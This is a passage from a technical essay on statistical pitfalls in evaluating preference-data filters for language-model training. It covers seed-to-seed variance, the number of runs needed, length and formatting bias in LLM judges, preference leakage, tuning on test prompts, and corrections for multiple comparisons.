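The overall scores have a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every data and recipe effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one effect of 6.9 points, from a change in the second phase of training, because they had estimated it across 15 independently trained models (p = 0.0008). With enough runs, a real effect can therefore be detected even if it is smaller than the range between runs.

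The spread also depended on the metric. Over the same three seeds, the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the reasoning was always in Greek. Researchers testing a preference filter need to measure the spread of the win rate itself, because a stable training loss or response length would not guarantee a stable win rate.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested a data filter. They scored each reasoning example by how clearly its text showed a problem being worked through, with mistakes noticed and corrected, and kept the top 15,607 of about 62,600. The model trained on these examples scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on 15,607 random examples and 69.5 for one trained on all the examples. Before the experiment, they had predicted that selection would raise the score by more than 2 points, but they conclude that data selection has no effect.

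That conclusion is too strong, as their earlier positive findings were, because they report only one score for each dataset. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 4.4 \approx 6.2$ points, and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of selection is about −12 to +13 points. Their filter did no better than random selection in this test, but the test could easily have missed a benefit of 5 points.

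### The formula for the number of runs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the score between runs of the same recipe, and let $n$ be the number of runs in each arm, where one arm is the filter and the other the baseline. Each arm's average has a variance of $s^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have a 90% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true gain $d$ must be $1.96 + 1.28$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

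$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{d}\right)^2 .$$

With $s = 4.4$, detecting a gain of 6.3 points requires 11 runs per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points requires 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not do that many runs in either case. In a more stable setup with $s = 1$, the formula gives only 1 and 3 runs per arm for the same gains.

| True gain (points) | Runs per arm, $s = 1$ | Runs per arm, $s = 2$ | Runs per arm, $s = 4.4$ |
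|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 84 | 407 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 102 |
| 3.2 | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| 6.3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low because researchers usually have to estimate $s$ from the same runs, and a t-test, which allows for this, needs one or two more runs per arm. Accepting 80% power, as in the earlier calculations for test prompts, would reduce the numbers by about a quarter.

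By these numbers, some published gains are much easier to confirm than others. BeeS beat a random subset of UltraFeedback by about 7 points, which a few runs per arm could confirm if $s$ is 1 or 2. The filter of Qi and colleagues beat random selection by 1 or 2 points, which would take 6 to 21 runs per arm to confirm even with $s = 1$. BeeS beat the implicit margin alone by 0.2 or 0.3 points on UltraFeedback. Confirming a gain of 0.3 points would take more than 200 runs per arm, so an experiment of ordinary size could not show that the second margin helps there.

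If the two arms have different spreads, $s_A^2 + s_B^2$ replaces $2s^2$ in the formula, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two standard deviations. A filtered run might vary more than a full run because it uses fewer pairs. Zhou and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.25 between the size of the training set and the spread. For a random-subset baseline, researchers should draw a new subset for every run, so that the measured spread includes variation from both the draw and the training. Repeating the training on a single subset would measure only how good that subset was.

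Extra training runs do not reduce the error from the choice of test prompts, because every model answers the same prompts. An experiment therefore needs enough test prompts as well as enough runs.

### Estimating the spread from a few runs

The formula requires a value for $s$, which three runs estimate only very roughly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation of 4.4. With those limits as $s$, the formula gives between 3 and about 400 runs per arm for a 6.3-point gain. More runs narrow the interval quickly at first. If the measured standard deviation is 1 point, the interval is 0.5 to 6.3 after three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 after five and 0.7 to 1.8 after ten.

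Even these intervals assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which may not be true of the three Greek runs. Two scored near 76, and the third scored almost 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that runs occasionally fail, perhaps one in three, but a single failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The failure was partly a formatting problem, since 41% of that run's answers lacked the line that the scoring program reads.

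Suppose one run in three fails this way and scores 8 points low, while all other runs score the same. Two equally good recipes, trained once each, would then differ by 8 points in four comparisons out of nine. With three runs each, their averages would still differ by more than 5 points in 19% of comparisons. In a third of cases, a recipe's three runs would all fail or all succeed, so the researchers would measure zero spread and conclude that their training was stable.

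Rarer failures are even easier to miss. If one run in ten collapses, five runs will include no collapse 59% of the time. The measured $s$ will then be too small, and the formula will recommend too few runs. In Oh and colleagues' online DPO experiments, standard deviations over three seeds ranged from 0.1 to almost 39 points, partly because some runs destroyed the model.

When some runs collapse, a mean and standard deviation describe the results badly. It is more informative to report every score, count the collapses in each arm, and compare the remaining runs separately. Researchers should define a collapse before looking at the results and use the same definition for both arms. A filter that only prevents collapses is more valuable to a developer who can train just once than to one who can recognise a bad run and start again.

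### Matched seeds

One way to need fewer runs is to train both arms with the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair of runs. As with shared test prompts, luck that both arms have in common cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two arms' scores, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = 2(1-\rho)\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,s}{d}\right)^2 ,$$

so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, and a correlation of zero saves nothing.

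Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, used matched seeds to test VEP-RL, a reinforcement learning method for questions about images. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with VEP-RL and three times with DAPO, the strongest baseline for that model. The seed set the order of the data and the random sampling of answers during training. The scores are average accuracies over 14 benchmarks:

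| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

The three gains average 3.15 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the standard error of the average is $0.61/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$. Dividing the average by its standard error gives $t = 9.0$ and a p-value of 0.012. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points. This interval reflects only training variation, because Xiao and colleagues treat the 14 benchmarks as fixed.

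Matching the runs did not help here. The DAPO scores have a standard deviation of 0.32 and the VEP-RL scores 0.34. If the runs had been unrelated, the gains would have had a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.32^2 + 0.34^2} \approx 0.47$ points, which is less than the 0.61 observed. An ordinary unpaired t-test gives $t \approx 11.7$ and a narrower interval, from 2.4 to 3.9 points. The interval is narrower partly because the paired test has only three differences from which to estimate the spread. It therefore requires $t$ to exceed 4.3, whereas an unpaired test on the same six scores requires only 2.8. With so few runs, researchers should choose the test before they see the scores, or they may be tempted to report whichever p-value is smaller.

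Matched seeds will probably help little in tests of preference filters, because two arms that use different preference pairs cannot process them in the same order, even with the same seed. Under LoRA, a shared seed can still give both arms the same starting adapter weights. In full training, both arms start from the same model whatever the seed, so matching seeds gives them little else in common. Matching takes no extra compute, but it justifies planning fewer runs only after a few matched pairs of runs have shown a positive correlation between the two arms' results.

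The extra runs for VEP-RL were most useful for estimating $s$. The estimate is about 0.33 points, which is so small that, according to the formula, detecting a 3-point gain takes less than one run per arm. The first pair of runs had already given nearly the right answer, but nobody could have known that without the others. Averaging over 14 benchmarks, with eight answers to every question, probably helped keep the spread low.

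### Are DPO results stable enough to skip repetition?

Deng and colleagues defend their single runs by saying that such experiments are costly and that their results are fairly robust. If the results are robust, the cost is less of a problem, because a stable setup needs few runs.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used DPO to improve a model that reconstructs a text from the internal state of another language model. Another model then answered questions using the reconstruction, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The gains from DPO varied little across five seeds. The score for recovering the general meaning rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the score for recovering details rose by 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

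However, this experiment compared DPO with no DPO, and a filter usually makes a smaller difference than that. A spread of 1.0 points is negligible beside a 9-point gain, but it can be as large as the effect of a filter. Even if a filter experiment had the same spread, detecting a true gain of 1 point would take about $(3.24 \times 1.0/1)^2 \approx 11$ matched pairs of runs.

The BeeS results provide some further support. Deng and colleagues compared BeeS with the full dataset in seven settings, each a separate training comparison. The length-controlled gains average 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 and a standard error of 1.1, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain the average gain, although the seven comparisons are not fully independent. However, a gain of 1.4 or 1.8 points for a particular model could still be due to the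 seed.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found the opposite of stability. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak in a group conversation. They then measured how far its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. To do so, they removed the second half of the reasoning, replaced all of it with meaningless filler in a separate test, and compared how many decisions changed. A positive value means that the content mattered. They trained three models with each of two rewards:

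| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for relying on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six values are statistically significant when tested on the evaluation examples (p ≤ 0.02), yet two runs with the same reward differ in sign. Someone who trained once with each reward could have reported that the bonus raised reliance by 0.18 or lowered it by 0.047, depending on the seeds. Over all the runs, the bonus raised reliance by 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, which is too uncertain to show whether it raises or lowers reliance. Mendi and Bent conclude that a comparison of training methods should count runs, not test examples, as its independent observations.

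They extend this advice to preference optimization but did not test it there, and reinforcement learning may well be less stable than preference optimization. Zhang and Ranganath recommend several seeds for methods that optimize win rate directly, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, because these methods are hard to optimize. For DPO, they recommend choosing among checkpoints by win rate instead. The results of Oh and colleagues show that DPO can also be very unstable, at least when a model trains on its own responses. Stability seems to depend on the model, the data and the measure, so a few repeated runs in the setup being studied are still needed, even if DPO is generally described as robust.

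### What repetition would cost

Deng and colleagues report that a full UltraFeedback run takes nine hours on four graphics processors, or 36 GPU-hours. A run on a tenth of the pairs should therefore take about 3.6 GPU-hours. Five filtered runs and five random-subset runs would together take about 36 GPU-hours, the same as one full run.

With a t-test, five runs per arm would have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about $2.3s$. That would be enough to detect BeeS's 7-point lead over its random subset even if $s$ were 3 points, but a 1-point gain would be detectable only if $s$ were below about 0.4 points.

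Selecting data and evaluating models add little to the total cost. All five filtered runs can use the same subset if the claim is only about that subset. For a claim about BeeS as a procedure, the runs should also vary the 2,000 randomly chosen pairs used to train its small selector model. Each new set of pairs requires retraining the selector and rescoring the dataset with it, but the external margins stay the same. Judging ten models on AlpacaEval 2 would cost less than $100.

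In other projects, the stages before training use more compute than the training itself. Zhao and colleagues list about 1.9 GPU-hours for a typical DPO training run and 3.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model, while generating and scoring the candidate responses took about 10 GPU-hours. If researchers reuse those responses, each new seed requires only another training run and evaluation, but the result holds only for that set of responses.

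The argument is weaker for the full-dataset baseline, because each repetition takes another 36 GPU-hours. However, the two arms need not have the same number of runs. If they have the same spread, the most efficient plan gives each arm a number of runs inversely proportional to the square root of its GPU-hours per run. A full run takes ten times as many GPU-hours as a filtered one, so this means about three filtered runs for every full run. Three full and ten filtered runs would take 144 GPU-hours and give a standard error of $0.66s$, while four of each would take 158 GPU-hours and give $0.71s$.

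Some groups have repeated training that takes much more compute. One VEP-RL run on the 9-billion-parameter model took 89 hours on eight GPUs, or about 714 GPU-hours, which is 20 times as many as a full BeeS run. Xiao and colleagues trained this model three times with VEP-RL and three times with DAPO. They repeated training for only one of their three models, which is a sensible compromise when repeating it for all of them would take too much compute.

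For the largest models, even a second run may be too expensive. Researchers can then measure how much results vary between runs of a smaller model, but they would have to assume that the large model's results vary by a similar amount, and existing studies offer little support for that. Without that assumption, a single run of each recipe supports only the claim that one trained model beats another.

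## False gains from the judge and from tuning on the test prompts

More test prompts and training runs reduce random error, but not errors that recur in every run. If the judge favours long answers, a filter that makes a model wordier will seem to work however many prompts and seeds the researchers use. Tuning on the test prompts can cause a similar problem. If researchers pick the keep rate that scored best on those prompts, its score will partly reflect a chance fit to them, which will also raise the scores of retrained models tested on the same prompts.

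### Long answers and length control

Dubois and colleagues showed how much length alone can change a raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the prompts either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, and a judge compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. Asking Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4% without any training.

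Preference training can also lengthen answers. When Lu and colleagues ran DPO on all of UltraFeedback, the average answer from the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model grew from 262 to 372 tokens. A filter that keeps pairs with longer chosen responses would probably lengthen answers further.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a logistic regression, which Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's preferences for each model:

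$$q_i = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta_i/s) + \psi\,\gamma_i\big)$$

$q_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to prompt $i$, and $\theta$ is the model's overall advantage over the reference. $\Delta_i$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. $\gamma_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt, estimated from all the models on the leaderboard. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little effect.

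After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, and averages the predictions. In an invented example, suppose the other two terms add up to −1.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then $0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.61$, and the predicted preference is 36%, compared with 23% without the length term.

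Controlling for length works fairly well. GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between concise and detailed answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Length control shrinks Selective DPO's raw gains over full-dataset DPO by roughly 30%, to 12.0 points with Mistral-7B and 6.7 with Llama-3-8B. Both full-dataset models score higher with length control than without it, which suggests that their answers were mostly shorter than the reference, while both filtered models score lower, so their answers were probably longer.

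Length matters more when Gao and colleagues compare their method, Selective DPO, with WPO, a strong DPO variant that gives pairs different weights. Controlling for length cuts Selective DPO's lead in win rate by about half, from 5.2 to 2.7 points with Mistral and from 3.1 to 1.8 with Llama. Most of its gain over ordinary DPO remains after the same adjustment.

Gao and colleagues suggest that biased data may be why their method tends to produce long answers. The cause is not obvious, because the filter does not just keep the longest responses. When they divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, response lengths overlapped heavily, and the difficult pairs, which the filter discards, tended to have slightly longer responses.

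Length cannot explain the gain in some of the BeeS results. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with data that the model generated during training, Llama-3-8B Base wrote shorter answers after three rounds with BeeS than without it, averaging 2,565 characters instead of 2,736, but its raw win rate was 3 points higher.

### What length control misses

The regression adjusts only for length. A filter might also favour chosen responses with headings, bullet points and bold text, and a judge might reward those features. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured five judge models' preferences for length and formatting, using pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another set, one answer used markdown formatting and the other gave the same content in plain prose. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer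 or formatted answer, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it always chose the other answer.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five. They used ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings, and correlated the judge's verdict with the difference in length between answers.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Correlation of verdict with length (Norman and colleagues) |
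|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |

The two studies seem to disagree about length because they measure different things. Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length, whereas ordinary answers also differ in quality, which can hide a preference for length. With the 2,391 comparisons in this version of MT-Bench, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, yet the correlations for all 21 judges are below 0.011, so the measure may be missing something. Norman and colleagues also limit the finding to one set of judging instructions. Soumik's scores are imprecise too. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 could easily be due to chance, but +0.40 could not.

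Neither study includes GPT-4 Turbo, the default judge for AlpacaEval 2, so Dubois and colleagues' prompting experiment is still the best evidence about that judge's preference for longer responses.

The preference for markdown is a greater concern, because length control does not remove it. Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure has a standard error of about 9 points, so it clearly differs from 97% but not from 73%. Researchers can check for this problem by counting headings, lists and bold text in the answers from the filtered and baseline models.

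Some judges also favour whichever answer comes first. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for the least biased judge and 19 for the most biased. This bias matters less when comparing filters, because AlpacaEval randomises the order and uses the same order for both models.

Length control can also remove credit for real quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a 2026 paper, describes an earlier analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. That analysis also introduced AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the lengths of the two answers instead of correcting the scores afterwards.

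Response lengths in the training data can even change how well a model does on tests without a judge. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The model's average score on five benchmarks with checkable answers was 49.7% before this training, 51.0% after training on longer chosen responses and 40.6% after training on shorter ones. A filter that happens to discard pairs with shorter chosen responses might therefore produce a real gain, but a simple length rule might produce the same gain.

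### When the filter and the judge share a bias

Suppose a reward model overrates bulleted lists. If researchers use it to filter preference data, it will keep more pairs in which the chosen response contains a list, and the model trained on those pairs will write more lists. If the same reward model then grades the answers, the score will rise even if people find the answers no better. Testing on more prompts or repeating the training with more seeds would not reveal the problem.

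The filter and judge may share a bias even if they are different models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses written by the language model they were built from. Two reward models built from the same language model could therefore both favor its responses.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related bias. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each wrote answers to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two trained models against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a model's win rate from the judge that wrote its training answers exceeds its average win rate across both judges. It averaged 23.6% over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

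In a second experiment, closer to preference filtering, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini only to label pairs of existing responses, then trained on those labels with DPO. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. At win rates near 50%, a score of 2.7% means the related judge gave a model a win rate about 2.7 points higher than the other judge did, and many reported gains from filtering are no larger than that.

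Comparing a filtered model with a baseline should remove much of this bias, because both models learn from the same annotator's labels. But the filter can still add bias. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval 2's judge is a related model. A filter that learns from those labels and keeps the clearest pairs may select those that best reflect GPT-4's preferences. That would raise scores from a GPT-4 judge more than scores from people, though how much more is unknown.

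In the main results for BeeS and Selective DPO, GPT-4 models judge the answers but do not filter the preference data. BeeS filters partly with a Skywork reward model, and Selective DPO uses no reward model. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the models. When that judge was weak, the win rate could exceed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

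### Checking with other judges, people and benchmarks

An unrelated judge should have no connection to the filter, the labels or the models that wrote the training responses. Switching to a different version from the same company may not be enough. When Li and colleagues replaced the judges with other models from the same series, the leakage score was still 8.9%, compared with 2.8% for models from older series by the same companies.

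Unrelated judges can still share a bias. In Soumik's tests, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly preferred markdown. The leakage score only compares one judge with another, so it cannot detect a shared bias. It was close to zero for models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which could mean either that the judges were fair or that they had the same preferences.

A judge's record on another benchmark is also a poor guide to how well it will judge a study's own test prompts. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by agreement with the reference labels, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. Researchers therefore need human ratings for a sample of their own test prompts.

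A judge can agree with people on most prompts and still favour one model, if most of its mistakes go that way. Li and colleagues measure this with error bias, which applies directly to tests of filters. Suppose people compare answers from the filtered and baseline models on 200 prompts and prefer each model on 100. The judge wrongly picks the filtered model on 30 of the 100 prompts where people preferred the baseline, and wrongly picks the baseline on 15 of the other 100. The error bias is 30% − 15% = 15 percentage points. The filtered model would win 115 of the 200 comparisons, or 57.5%, even though people preferred the two models equally often.

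Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an error bias of 17.8 points when judging models trained on its own outputs. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points. Researchers may therefore be able to remove most of the bias if they have suitable examples for calibration.

People can also check the filter itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, uses reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse, and compares random samples of both kinds of decision with human judgment. For one older reward model tested as an alternative, people agreed with 72% of the decisions to keep a label and 61% of the decisions to reverse one. This kind of check shows whether a filter finds labelling errors, but not whether training on its output improves a model.

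Benchmarks with checkable answers can reveal losses that a chat judge misses. Gao and colleagues tested Selective DPO on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness. Compared with full-dataset DPO, the average score fell by 2.1 points for Mistral-7B, 1.3 for Llama-3-8B and 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, and rose by 0.6 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The large gains in win rate therefore did not come with a general improvement in ability. The choice of keep rate also depends on what the researchers measure, since keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's benchmark average from 58.4% to 62.1%, above full-dataset DPO.

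### Choosing a keep rate on the test prompts

Gao and colleagues chose the 50% keep rate for UltraFeedback from a chart of scores during training. Those scores used the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts as their main results but a different judge, a reward model called ArmoRM. They also suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to tune the keep rate.

Suppose ten keep rates are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The highest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the keep rate with the highest score looks about 2.2 points better than it is. If the keep rates are tested on the same prompts, their scores share part of the error, and that part does not affect which one scores highest. A correlation of $\rho$ between the errors multiplies this overestimate by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

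| Settings tried | Inflation with independent errors (points) | Inflation with a correlation of 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Using a different judge for the final test reduces the inflation further, because only luck that affects both judges' scores still counts. If ArmoRM's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with GPT-4 Turbo's, the figures would be halved. Selective DPO's length-controlled gains of 12.0 and 6.7 points are much too large for this kind of tuning to explain, but it could account for all of a 1- or 2-point gain.

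If researchers train each setting once and report the winning model without retraining it, they also select for a lucky seed. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs, the total error is $\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$ points, and the best of ten settings scores about 3.2 points too high. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds removes the bias from seed selection, but the bias from selecting on the test prompts remains.

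*RePO* (2025), which presents a training method with a built-in filter, compares six filtering strengths on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Scores rise with moderate filtering, then fall as the filtering gets stronger. This pattern appears for two models, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. Still, the highest score on such a curve is partly due to luck, so it should not also serve as the final result.

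Researchers can avoid this by tuning on separate validation prompts and using the test prompts only once, for the chosen setting. Noise in the validation scores may lead to a slightly worse choice, but it cannot inflate the final result. If no other suitable prompts are available, researchers can use 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts for tuning and the other 605 for the final test. The smaller test set raises the standard error by only about 15%, from 1.4 to 1.6 points.

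### Correcting for several comparisons

Reporting many comparisons creates a similar risk. If a filter has no effect in any of 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and only the results before that one count as significant. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,k/m$, finds the last one within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

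The seven raw gains of BeeS over the full dataset show the difference. The p-values below are estimates that use the earlier rule of thumb for paired standard errors:

| Model and training data | Gain (points) | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct | 5.5 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
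| Llama-3-8B Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 3.6 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 3.9 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 4.0 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B Instruct | 2.9 | 0.096 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method keeps three of the five gains that are significant on their own, because it stops at the fourth row. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all five. Holm's method suits a paper that names particular models as successes, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for filters worth testing again.

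Soumik applied Holm's correction to 20 comparisons of ways to make judges agree better with people. Five had p-values below 0.05 before the correction, and three remained significant after it.

Both corrections work only if researchers count every comparison they made. If they tried 20 filters and reported the best five, a correction for five is too weak. Neither correction reduces an inflated gain or accounts for variation between training runs.

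### Unequal tuning and copied baselines

A filter can also appear to help because the filtered model was tuned more carefully than the baseline. Suppose five learning rates give true win rates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the five will be about 1.7 points above the average. If the filtered model gets the best learning rate and the baseline gets an average one, the learning rate alone will make the filtered model better by that amount. This difference is real, so testing with more prompts and seeds will confirm it.

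Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO but only three when they reran WPO on Llama-3-8B, and they copied the scores for ordinary DPO. Deng and colleagues used the same training settings for BeeS and its baselines. That is fairer, but a learning rate that suits 6,000 clear pairs may be too low for 6,000 random ones. The fairest approach is to try the same settings for every method and choose the best one for each on validation prompts.

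Copying scores adds differences in data and code to a comparison. Lu and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 43.4% for a public Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained with SimPO, but only 31.3% when they ran SimPO themselves on the standard UltraFeedback dataset. The public model was trained on a different, improved version of the data. Copying its score as the SimPO result for UltraFeedback would overstate that result by 12 points, as much as Selective DPO's largest length-controlled gain.

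Scores can differ widely even when the method and dataset have the same names. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on the whole of UltraFeedback, Lu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 23.2%, and Deng and colleagues report 28.6%. BeeS scored 30.0% with the same starting model and dataset. Its gain is 1.4 points over the baseline that Deng and colleagues trained themselves, but would have been 6.8 points if they had used Lu and colleagues' score instead.

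Software can change a score even when the model and data stay the same. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a reward model agreed with 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% of the labels in an UltraFeedback test set when the program processed one, two or three examples at a time. Fixing how the program prepared the text reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. The post concludes that errors of 1 to 3% are unavoidable for most results of this kind. Before relying on a copied baseline, researchers should therefore check that their own evaluation reproduces the published score of at least one of the published models.

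## Why two datasets cannot establish a general effect

An experiment with enough prompts and runs, a suitable judge and a well-tuned baseline can show that a filter helps on one preference dataset. Researchers often add a second dataset and then describe the filter as generally effective. Results from Deng and colleagues for Llama-3.2-3B show how much that conclusion can depend on the choice of two datasets.

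The model was trained on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, the dialogues in HH, and UltraFeedback. The table gives the gain over 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset, in percentage points of win rate. The last row is for training on all the pairs.

| Training data | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest implicit margins | −15.8 | +8.0 | +7.0 |
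| Largest external margins | +19.8 | −2.0 | +8.3 |
| Low-Gap | −5.3 | +5.8 | +0.7 |
| BeeS | +36.8 | +6.0 | +8.8 |
| Full dataset | −9.8 | +7.8 | −1.9 |

The implicit-margin filter loses to random selection only on TL;DR, and the external-margin filter loses only on HH, so either would have looked reliable if tested only on its other two datasets. The choice of datasets also determines which of these two filters looks better. The implicit margin leads by an average of 4.3 points on HH and UltraFeedback, but the external margin leads by an average of 18.4 points on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. Testing only on HH and UltraFeedback would also have favoured Low-Gap. Only BeeS beats random selection on all three datasets.

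Each score comes from a single run, but random variation in training is unlikely to explain the whole loss on TL;DR. If single runs varied as much as the three Greek-language runs described earlier, the standard error of the loss would rise from 3.4 to 7.1 points, and the loss would still be 2.2 standard errors from zero.

The three columns differ in more than their preference data. The judge compared the UltraFeedback models with text-davinci-003 on the AlpacaEval prompts, but the TL;DR and HH models each answered 400 prompts from their own dataset, and the judge's instructions differed too. Deng and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.5 for TL;DR and 0.1 for the other two. The filtered and random runs shared these settings, so each comparison is fair, but the settings may partly explain why a filter helps in one column and hurts in another.

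Changing the test can reverse a result even when the training data stays the same. Diddee and Ippolito compared models trained on a full instruction dataset with models trained on subsets of it. The full-dataset models consistently did better on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, but the subset models did about as well or better on the other benchmarks.

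### Two wins out of two

If a filter has no effect, it is equally likely to score above or below random selection on any dataset. It will then beat random selection on both of two datasets with probability 1/4. The chance is higher if researchers can choose which datasets to report. If they test four, a filter with no effect will score higher than random selection on at least two of them 69% of the time.

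The sign test turns this reasoning into a p-value. The two-sided version also counts a clean sweep of losses, because that would be equally surprising, so for $n$ wins out of $n$ it gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n .$$

Winning on two out of two datasets gives $p = 0.5$, and winning on five out of five gives 0.063. A filter that wins on every dataset needs six datasets to reach significance, at $p = 0.031$. If it loses on one, it needs eight wins out of nine.

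The sign test ignores the size of the gains. A t interval uses them, but it has to estimate from the same few numbers how much gains vary between datasets. For $n$ datasets with an average gain $\bar{g}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the average is

$$\bar{g} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

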